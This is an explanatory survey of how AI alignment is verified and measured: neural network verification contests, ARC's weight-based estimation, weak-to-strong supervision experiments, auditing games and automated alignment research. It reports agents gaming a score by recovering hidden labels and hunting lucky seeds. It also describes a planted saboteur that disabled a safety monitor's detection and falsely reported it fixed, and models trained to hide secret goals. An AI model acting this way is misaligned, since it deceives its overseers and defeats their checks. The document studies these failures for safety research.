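Researchers who build these tools, called neural network verifiers, compare them in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the contest held in July. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The results list 13 tools. Eight teams took part the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

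The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers had built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

These success rates depend on the choice of problems. The largest network has 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers), but each problem about it concerns only slight changes to the pixels of a single photograph, in some cases to just one pixel. The contest also includes transformers, the design behind large language models. The ones in the contest have about 70,000 parameters, compared with trillions in the largest language models, and classify small pictures correctly about 60% of the time.

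Larger changes to the input make proofs much harder too. One image classifier, trained to be easy to verify, gets 83.54% of its test pictures right. For 66.04% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stays right if no pixel changes by more than 2/255 of the brightness scale. A similar classifier got 57.19% right, and α,β-CROWN could prove this for 35.49% of the pictures with changes of up to 8/255.

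A counterexample from the competition is a certificate, because the organizers can run the network on it. When a tool reports that a property holds, it supplies no proof that others can check, though Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal. Until then, people have to trust the tool, which is much more complicated than Lean's kernel. The organizers can detect a false "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. One tool, SobolBox, reports that a property holds after searching a sample of inputs. Its developer concedes that this method is unsound, but the results still count 204 of these answers.

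Two sets of problems with known answers are meant to catch such errors. One contains counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss, and the other uses the logic puzzles described above.

Rounding causes a further gap, because most verifiers reason about exact numbers but a computer running the network rounds them. Earlier contests allowed for this by accepting counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be marked correct. The 2026 rules accept only counterexamples within the permitted inputs, but one very close to the limit may still succeed on one computer and fail on another.

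### A box that is supposed to hold a meaning

Changing pixels by 2/255 is a clear mathematical condition, but most alignment questions are about meaning. One set of problems in the competition tries to express such a question mathematically. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when asked, so a small network has to recognize when a user is asking this, however the user words the question.

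The designers collected questions of this kind and produced variations of each by changing letters, replacing words and having a language model rewrite the whole sentence. Another model turned each variation into a list of 30 numbers. The designers then found the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the variations of a question, and the verifier had to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The network has only about 4,000 parameters.

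The proof covers infinitely many points, but another user may word the same question in a way that falls outside the box, and the box may contain points that correspond to a different question. A verifier can't check whether the box matches the question's meaning, just as Lean's kernel can't detect a misformalization.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

**Compact proofs** concern how often a network is right over all its possible inputs, rather than over inputs close to one photograph. Gross and colleagues (2024) used them on one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behavior.

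Four numbers from 0 to 63 have 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible combinations, so we can prove the network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. With 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁶ inputs, which is too many to test. Suppose someone explains that the network gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it. We could check the first part by comparing the weights for all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of numbers, and the second by checking each of the 64 numbers separately. We could then use the results to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network.

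*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form of the method. A program takes a network's weights and an explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A wrong explanation gives a weak bound, perhaps 0%, but never a false one. People could therefore accept explanations from an AI system they don't trust, and grade them by how tight the bound is.

The main obstacle is that no explanation accounts for everything in a network, and a proof has to assume that the errors from the unexplained parts all push the result in the same direction. Suppose there are 100 unexplained terms, each of which could shift the result by 0.01 in either direction. In the worst case they shift it by 1, but if their directions are random, they mostly cancel and the total shift is typically about 0.1. In larger networks, the worst-case total soon becomes too large for the bound to be useful.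 Gross and colleagues studied only a toy task, and they suggested that future work might settle for guarantees about the typical case.

### Estimating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group founded by Paul Christiano, studies the typical case. Its long-term aim is to answer questions such as "Are there unusual situations in which the system would undermine human control?" (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Tests are a poor way to answer this because random inputs will probably miss a very rare failure, and a capable model may recognize a test and behave well.

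ARC tries to calculate the answer from the network's weights instead. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the ReLU's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The formula gives this immediately, while an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to networks with several layers and random weights. At each layer, the method calculates the mean and spread of the signals and measures of how far they depart from a bell curve, then passes these on to the next layer. With 256 neurons per layer and the same amount of computing, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers,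 the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The researchers also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. With as much computation as 5,695 samples would require, the method's typical error was under 30% even for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. That many samples would almost always include no such event.

None of these estimates is a certificate. Wu and colleagues prove that the method's error is small on average over random networks, for a fixed number of layers and a certain class of switches. The error could still be large on a particular network, and the theorem does not apply to trained networks, which are the ones people use.

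Trained networks are much harder, even tiny ones. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has worked mostly on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full explanation |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less a full explanation |
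| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Explanation of 5 of the 16 internal neurons |

The researchers could calculate the smallest model's error rate almost exactly. The model should switch its answer where the two numbers are equal, which is a diagonal line if we plot one number against the other. Its weights put the switch about 1/4,096 of a radian off the diagonal on each side of the origin. The model is wrong only in the two slivers between the diagonal and the line where it actually switches. Together, the slivers span about 1/2,048 of a radian, or about 1/13,000 of a full circle.

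This approach treats each region of the plot separately, and the number of regions grows exponentially as the list gets longer. For the 432-parameter model, ARC found neurons that keep track of the largest number seen so far and of the largest with one number left out. It used this idea to build a larger model by hand that is right 99% of the time. But it could not use its partial explanation to estimate the trained model's accuracy as well as sampling does, and it would count doing so as a major breakthrough. In his August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described this target as surprisingly difficult.

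ARC's approach relies on a conjecture, discussed in the talk *Low probability estimation*, that a method using a network's structure can estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says that nobody can yet predict from the weights of GPT-5.6 how often it will solve simple random math problems. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical, and puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the approach worked, an explanation might reveal that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. This would address the hardest condition for language models to meet, which is behaving the same way when nobody is examining them.

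### A contest that a search can enter

ARC has turned part of this problem into a public contest with no limit on the use of AI. Entrants submit a program that takes the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed computing budget. The score is based on the squared error, so small gains in accuracy improve it. AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest with ARC, calculates the reference answers by running each network on a very large sample. The final ranking uses networks that no entrant has seen.

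The evaluator's weak point is that it must count how much computing each program uses. ARC warned at the start that programs could cheat the counter, for example by changing numbers in its memory. The first phase allowed calculations outside the counter and measured them by how many seconds they took. The second phase, which closed in October 2026, banned these calculations, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

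In the first phase, with networks 32 layers deep, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey written with AI help, cites one team's figures in which a method that uses no samples had about eight times the squared error of a carefully designed sampling method. The survey also reports that two entries at the top of the public ranking, with lower errors than any published method could explain, disappeared when the organizers rescored the submissions. For the second phase, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower, which gives methods like ARC's a better chance.

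The contest shows that AI systems can already work on a piece of alignment research that has a numerical score. It is only a first step, because someone would have to adapt even a perfect estimator for random networks before we could use it to learn anything about a trained model.

### Theorems about idealized agents

Proofs in Lean can avoid the problem of network size, because a theorem can cover every system that meets its assumptions. The certificate is then an ordinary Lean proof. One such theorem, among AlphaProof Nexus's results, guarantees how fast an optimization method converges.

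Learning theory has many theorems about what tests can show. For example, a standard inequality applies when a model is tested on 10,000 independent cases. The chance that the measured failure rate differs from the true rate by 2 percentage points or more is at most 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.07%, however the model works. The "true rate" here is the failure rate on cases drawn the same way as the test cases. If users ask different questions, or the model can tell that it is being tested, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the failure rate in actual use, which is what people care about.

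Game theory has a well-known example about letting people switch off a machine. A robot is considering an action worth either +10 or −10 to its owner, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. It can act, switch itself off, or ask the owner, who knows the value and allows the action only if it is good:

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

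Asking is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the numbers. If the action is worth u, asking gives the larger of u and 0. This is never less than u or 0, so its average is never less than 0 or the average of u. Lean could easily check this argument. But the result depends on the owner deciding correctly. If the owner tosses a coin instead, asking is worth only 1, and the robot does better by acting.

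The theorem also assumes that the robot is trying to do what is best for its owner. For a language model, that is what we wanted to establish, and nobody can prove it from the weights. Theorems like these apply in principle to models of any size, but they don't yet establish that any particular model satisfies their assumptions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes combining such proofs into a guarantee about what an AI system does in the world. A **world model** describes the effects the system could have. A **safety specification** states the property the system must satisfy. A **verifier** then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

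Slides from the Topos Institute contain a small example that fits this pattern, a self-driving car with a neural network as its controller:

| Part | In the car example |
|---|---|
| World model | Rules for how the car moves and which observations are valid |
| Safety specification | The car is still on the road at the end |
| Verifier | A bound on the network's output, used in a proof by induction |

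The network receives two numbers, x and y. The proof requires the network's output to be within 1.25 of y − 2x whenever x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25. A neural network verifier can check this kind of claim, which covers every input in a square. The rest of the proof uses ordinary algebra, with no reference to the network's internals, to show that if the car is safe at one step, it is also safe at the next.

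The proof applies to a car that obeys the rules in the world model. On an icy road, a real car might break those rules even though every step of the proof is correct. The proposal recommends a cautious world model, which allows for more possibilities than are likely to occur, but someone still has to decide which possibilities to include. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) argues that even accurate predictions are not enough to establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or carrying out actions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for AI systems to learn world models that people can analyze formally, mostly as a goal for future research.

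Critics doubt above all that anyone can specify harm. It is easy to specify that a car stays on the road, but harder to specify that a chatbot must not help anyone commit a poisoning. The same sentence about a drug's lethal dose can help a nurse prevent a death or help a murderer cause one, so the specification has to refer to what readers will do with the sentence, and the world model has to predict that. We could forbid all such sentences and perhaps prove that the chatbot never writes one, but then it could not help the nurse. If we instead required the chance of causing a death to stay below one in a million, the world model would have to supply that probability, and the rule would still permit every harm short of death.

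The audit of Formal Conjectures showed that mathematicians get formal statements wrong fairly often, even when they agree on the intended meaning. Harm is harder to specify because people don't agree on what counts as harm. A powerful system optimized to satisfy a specification would also tend to find omissions in it.

Supporters can reply that the proposal doesn't require a complete theory of harm or a complete model of the world, because the level of detail needed depends on the specification and on where people use the system. Engineers already agree on many narrow specifications, such as keeping a drug pump within a safe dose or keeping two trains off the same stretch of track. This reply seems right for machines with one job. It works less well for a general assistant or an AI that does research, because their outputs can affect almost anything.

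A general system could still produce narrow things that people can verify. As with proof-carrying code, an untrusted AI could write the software for the drug pump and supply a proof that the dose never exceeds the limit. If the limit and the model of the pump are right, people could then use the pump safely without proving anything about the AI.

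## Alignment experiments scored against known answers

Researchers can't yet prove much about a large language model, but they can test alignment methods on questions whose answers they already know. They hide the answers, apply a method, and count how often it gets the right result. The count is exact, like the number of bins in a packing, but it doesn't measure how well the method works on questions that nobody can answer, which are the ones people want these methods for.

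### A weak teacher and a strong student

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their responses, which works as long as people can tell good responses from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether that code was safe to run. To study the problem before such models existed, the researchers used a small model in place of the human judges. **Weak-to-strong supervision** means training a stronger model using only the labels or feedback of a weaker one. The experiment has three steps:

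1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct answers. Then have it label new questions, which it does with many mistakes.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The result is the **performance gap recovered**, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student gets 75%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that copied all of the teacher's mistakes would also get 60%, for a PGR of 0, and a student that got 55% would have a PGR of −0.25. The measure is unreliable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. If the teacher gets 78% and the ceiling is 80%, one extra percentage point of student accuracy adds 0.5 to the PGR.

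A student model can do better than its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random. Suppose the teacher labels 100 questions that all have the same answer, and each label has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. A student that treats the questions as alike can choose the more common label, which is right about 97% of the time. But if the teacher always picks the longer of two responses, its mistakes follow a pattern, and the student can learn that pattern instead of the right rule. Burns and colleagues say that weak models' mistakes mostly follow patterns. They hope that a strong model has already learned enough about the task that the right rule will be easier for it to learn than the teacher's mistakes.

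Results with OpenAI's GPT-4 family depended heavily on the task. On standard language tests, with the weakest teacher and the strongest student, ordinary training recovered a median of about 25% of the performance gap. Training the student to favor its own confident answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's, raised this to nearly 80%. Ordinary training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when students predicted which chatbot responses people prefer, the task closest to real alignment training.

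EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the basic experiment with a small Qwen model as the teacher and a Llama model as the student. The student beat the teacher on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. The group then tried several ways of helping the student, but none worked consistently. Encouraging the student to be confident helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, which is weak evidence that it helps in general. The group could identify those 16 only because it had the correct answers.

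### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026 Wen and colleagues reported an experiment in which nine AI agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, tried to raise the PGR. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough that a training run took less than two hours. The three datasets covered different tasks: predicting which of two chatbot responses people preferred, judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and judging whether a piece of code was correct.

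The agents searched for better methods only on the chat dataset. Each worked in its own isolated environment, which contained none of the correct answers. An agent could send its predictions to a separate server any number of times, and the server returned the PGR. The agents also shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

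The researchers had given each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human one, according to Anthropic. Giving them a fixed sequence of steps also made them less successful. When they could choose their own steps, they tested an idea with little compute before starting a full training run.

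One of their methods, which scored 0.93, relied on the fact that a model's preference between two responses shouldn't depend on their order. An agent can test this without knowing which response is better, so after a first round of training on the teacher's labels, the method trained the student to be confident and to prefer the same response in either order. Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, since a model that always prefers the longer response is perfectly consistent, but it can help a student whose preferences are already roughly right.

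The comparison with people is less impressive than the scores of 0.97 and 0.23 suggest. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call it a "bounded human comparison". The result shows that agents can make fast and fairly cheap progress on this problem, but not that they would beat a team of specialists with the same time and freedom.

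### Raising the PGR without better supervision

The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher, much as AlphaEvolve had exploited faults in its evaluators. None of the researchers had predicted them:

- **Shortcuts in the data.** On the mathematics dataset, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher.
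- **Lucky seeds.** Training involves random choices, which a starting number called a seed determines. Some agents tried many seeds and kept the best result.
- **Recovering hidden labels.** Some agents used the scores from the server to work out the correct answers to questions they were unsure about.
- **Running the code.** Instead of having the student judge whether a piece of code was correct, an agent ran it on tests.

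Running code is a good way to find out whether it works, but it counts as cheating here because the experiment is supposed to represent a situation in which people have no such test.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. The researchers tried to patch the faults, but the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

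Even without any cheating, a search can inflate the score if it reuses the same test questions many times. Suppose 100 trained students all have a true accuracy of 75%, and we test each on 1,000 questions. Luck typically shifts a score by about 1.4 percentage points. If these shifts are independent between students, the best of the 100 will score about 78.4%. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, that student's PGR appears to be 0.92, when it is really 0.75.

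Wen and colleagues kept their test questions separate from the training questions, but they acknowledge that unlimited scoring meant the agents could tune against the test set. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high. A truly held-out test would avoid this problem.

Testing on questions from a different source would not have caught the shortcuts. The mathematics dataset had a second test set from a high-school competition, and the code dataset had one with harder problems. Methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on these too. For example, if the most common answer is usually right in both sets, a method that always chooses it will pass both tests. It would fail on problems that most solvers get wrong, where people would most need help. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

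### Trying the methods elsewhere

They tested two of the best methods from the chat dataset on mathematics and code, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human result. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

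These tests are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had not developed the methods on either dataset. They suggest the best method reflects something real about learning from weak labels. But there are only four results, from two methods on two datasets, and one of the four was harmful.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data about which responses people find helpful. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report calls it one of the top ideas and gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. So the trial may provide little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

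The method needed the untrained model to have its own fairly clear preferences between responses, and on the production data these preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences too simply, by having the model pick A or B without reasoning first. They may be right, but the trial still provides no evidence that the agents' methods work on large models.

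The code and data are public, but no independent group seems to have published a replication of the 0.97. A follow-up from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, scored agents on benchmarks for common failures rather than on PGR.

The closest outside evidence is about how such agents behave. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, describes three projects in which four to six Claude agents competed for the best score on a hidden test. In the first project, the scores rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought all the agents had done useful work. But the team then questioned copies of the agents partway through the work and found that one had decided the hidden test was mostly noise and had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row, hoping for a lucky score.

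In another project, the agents had to install a hidden behavior in a model so that further training would not remove it. They reached the top score almost immediately, so they invented harder tests and used them to find a better method. The team considers this its most successful project, because the agents could no longer raise their score. When the team repeated the project, the agents did much the same. Three projects can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that a score can distract agents from a task they are able to do.

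Removing the score altogether also works poorly, at least with models from mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents handled all the engineering, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and drew conclusions from small, unsuitable datasets. The original authors graded the agents' two papers and rejected both. They knew an AI had written them, which may have influenced the grades, though Kirgis and colleagues describe both as unambiguously poor.

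### Models with a planted flaw

Researchers can also hide a flaw in a model instead of hiding the answers to questions. Companies audit their models for bad behavior before releasing them, but when an audit finds nothing, the model may be fine or the auditors may have missed something. In an **auditing game**, one team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

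A human auditor can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI auditor can start fresh every time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three AI auditors that Anthropic developed in 2025. One investigated a model with a secret goal and found the goal in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many such agents raised this to 42%. Another held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviors, but people had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

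*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. In one test, a saboteur had to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. It switched off the monitor's detection of misbehavior and reported that the monitor was fixed.

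A human auditor correctly identified all five models within two hours, working from about 2,100 conversations that an automated auditor had produced. The automated auditor's own report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. It had detected clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but averaging the scores hid this evidence. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide their sabotage, so the game was easy. Treutlein and colleagues say that future tests should include models that conceal their aims or recognize when they are being tested.

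In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the models less forthcoming. They trained each of several versions of a Llama model to have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, using either documents describing the behavior or conversations demonstrating it. They also trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods for each, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An investigating agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior, succeeding if any guess was right.

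The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% of the time with the best extra tool. With this tool, a helper model wrote the openings of many texts, and the suspect model continued them outside its usual role as an assistant. The success rate was 86.6% on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from conversations, and most of that smaller benefit disappeared with the stronger training against confessing.

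Every AuditBench model has a flaw, so these figures don't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a harmless model. They also depend on how well each tool is built. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make the models more honest by altering their internal signals, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a better tool of this kind reached about 83% to 91% on the document-trained models, compared with about 35% to 39% for the original tool.

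The newest method does not require finding the situation that triggers a hidden behavior. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a suspect model on blatant examples of a bad behavior but let only a small share of its parameters change. A model that already has the behavior should learn it more easily than one that doesn't. The method distinguished all five models with planted flaws from harmless versions, which ten standard attacks could not do. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviors.

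Kane and colleagues then tested the method on behaviors that nobody had planted. Other researchers had found, through a large search for prompts, that one Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When only 5% of the trainable parameters could change, the model scored 64% as high on this behavior as it did when all of them could. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found. These results are better evidence about ordinary models than another planted flaw would be. But an auditor still has to guess which behavior to look for, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

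### From known answers to unknown ones

These experiments all assume that a method that works where researchers know the answer will also work where nobody does. Software testers have long relied on a similar assumption. Suppose a company plants 20 bugs in a program, and testers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If they found 75% of the real bugs, as they did of the planted ones, there were 40 real bugs and 10 remain. But the same results are possible if real bugs are only half as likely to be found as planted ones. In that case the testers found 37.5% of the real bugs, so there were 80 and 50 remain.

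Planted flaws in models can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), *How to train your model organism*, two models showed the same planted behavior about 71% of the time, but training had damaged one so badly that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. A tool that reads a model's unfinished predictions found more words related to the behavior in the undamaged model. Across 19 models, the tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. Training on documents can instead make a planted behavior easier to find, because it can leave traces of the behavior inside the model. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a planted model still resembles the original in other respects. This check removes some of these differences, but it can't show that an accidental flaw would look like a planted one.

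Burns and colleagues point out two reasons their experiment may be too optimistic. A future model may be very good at predicting what people will say, so it could learn to copy human mistakes more closely than today's strong models copy a small model's mistakes. The strong models had also probably seen discussions of many of the test tasks in their training text, whereas nobody has written down the answers to questions people can't answer.

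In the 2024 experiments, the effect of using a stronger student depended on the task. With the same teacher, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tests but less on chess puzzles. Someone who had studied only the language tests would therefore have predicted the wrong trend for chess.

Choosing a method for questions that nobody can answer would also be difficult, because attempts at them could not be scored. The agents reached 0.97 by comparing the scores of a great many attempts. People would have to choose a method using questions with known answers and then use it unchanged on the others. The transfer results are therefore a better guide than the 0.97, but even there the researchers knew the answers and could see that one method had failed on code.

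Known answers may still help rule methods out. If a method can't find a planted flaw, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler one. Such tests are less reliable for ruling out a method on models of a different size. Wen and colleagues found that some approaches mostly failed on their small models because the models weren't capable enough, and they think the same approaches might work on larger ones.

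The inference is weakest when the model may be trying to mislead people. A model that can tell which answers people can check could be honest only about those and get a perfect score on every test with known answers, so adding more such tests wouldn't help. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that even without such intent, research on questions that are hard to supervise will contain systematic errors that nobody detects.

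Researchers could make it harder for a model to tell which of its answers they can check by asking it questions that nobody has answered yet. They could ask it to predict the result of an experiment before running it, or choose a few questions at random and spend months finding the answers after the model has responded. This would work for questions that take a lot of work to answer, but not for those that people can't answer at all.

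Real audits sometimes provide this kind of evidence by accident, when someone finds a flaw that the auditors missed. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and noted some minor misbehavior that the company's alignment assessment had not caught. METR suspects that similar behaviors remain undiscovered, partly because the model may have recognized that it was being tested.

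## Benchmarks and audits as measures of alignment

Planted flaws help researchers judge an auditing method, but developers also need to know how an ordinary model behaves. They give it test prompts, or have other models question it, and score its responses. These scores are proxies for how the model will act outside the test, including in situations nobody has thought of.

### Two ways to score behavior

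A **behavioral benchmark** is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. For example, the deception benchmark MASK compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when asked plainly. A model might correctly answer that Australia's capital is Canberra, then answer Sydney when a user offers a $200 tip for the answer they want to hear. This counts as a lie because it contradicts the model's own answer. If the model gave Sydney both times, it would be mistaken rather than lying.

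In an **automated audit**, an auditor model invents a scenario instead of using fixed prompts, and tries to get the target model to misbehave. Another model judges the conversation. The open-source tool Petri works this way. The experiment described next uses a version of Petri in which the judge scores the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10. For jailbreaks, 1 means a clear refusal and 8 to 10 means concrete help with something harmful.

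An audit can test a model in situations that no benchmark includes, but its score depends on the judgment of two other models. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls automated auditing "very imperfect" but the best overall measure available.

### Ten failures to fix

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how AI agents tried to fix ten alignment failures in small open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in writing before seeing any results, and train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

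A separate program then scored the trained model. The agents knew which benchmarks the program used but never saw the test questions. They submitted models instead of predictions, so they couldn't work out hidden answers from the scores, as some agents had done in the April experiment. They were also forbidden to train on the output of a stronger model.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed:

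closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before training. If a model goes from 60% honest answers to 90%, the fraction of the gap closed is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. The formula resembles the PGR, but the target is a perfect score instead of the accuracy of a model trained on correct answers.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of their product:

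| Closed fractions | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

A method therefore scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark, which makes it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single test.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. The table gives the best geometric mean for each, and describes the held-out benchmark that the agents never saw:

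| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | Text-adventure games |
| Deception | Says what it believes is false when pressured | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing | 79% | Tasks that involve using tools |
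| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | A new kind of attack |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | Scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | European privacy law, from a benchmark already in use |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | New games from a benchmark already in use |
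| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% | False premises and repeated pushback |

The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn the quirks of the original tests. The evidence is weaker for power seeking and privacy, where the held-out questions came from one of the same benchmarks.

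The winning method for deception, devised by an agent, trained the model on pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model learned to correct a document that said Australia's capital is Sydney, and to accept one that said Canberra, before going on in either case. All the answers came from the model itself, so it was learning to stay consistent with what it had already learned. A simpler fix would have trained the model to ignore any text that accompanies a question, but then it would also have ignored legitimate instructions.

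### Abilities that the fixes may have damaged

A model could avoid lying or helping criminals by refusing every request, but nobody would want to use it. Chen and colleagues therefore tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

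This check catches only large drops. A model that follows 75% of 200 instructions has an interval of about 6 percentage points on either side, so two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by about 12 points. Chen and colleagues report that instruction-following got worse under all ten winning methods. It fell by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures, and every one of these methods passed the check. They say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that the model's abilities are unchanged. The claim in Anthropic's summary that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities" seems too strong.

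### Where the audits disagreed with the benchmarks

For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose one leading method by its held-out score, then used Petri to audit the model trained with it. The audits are a better test than the held-out benchmark because nobody had used them to choose the methods. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison, across conversations of one, three and five turns. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

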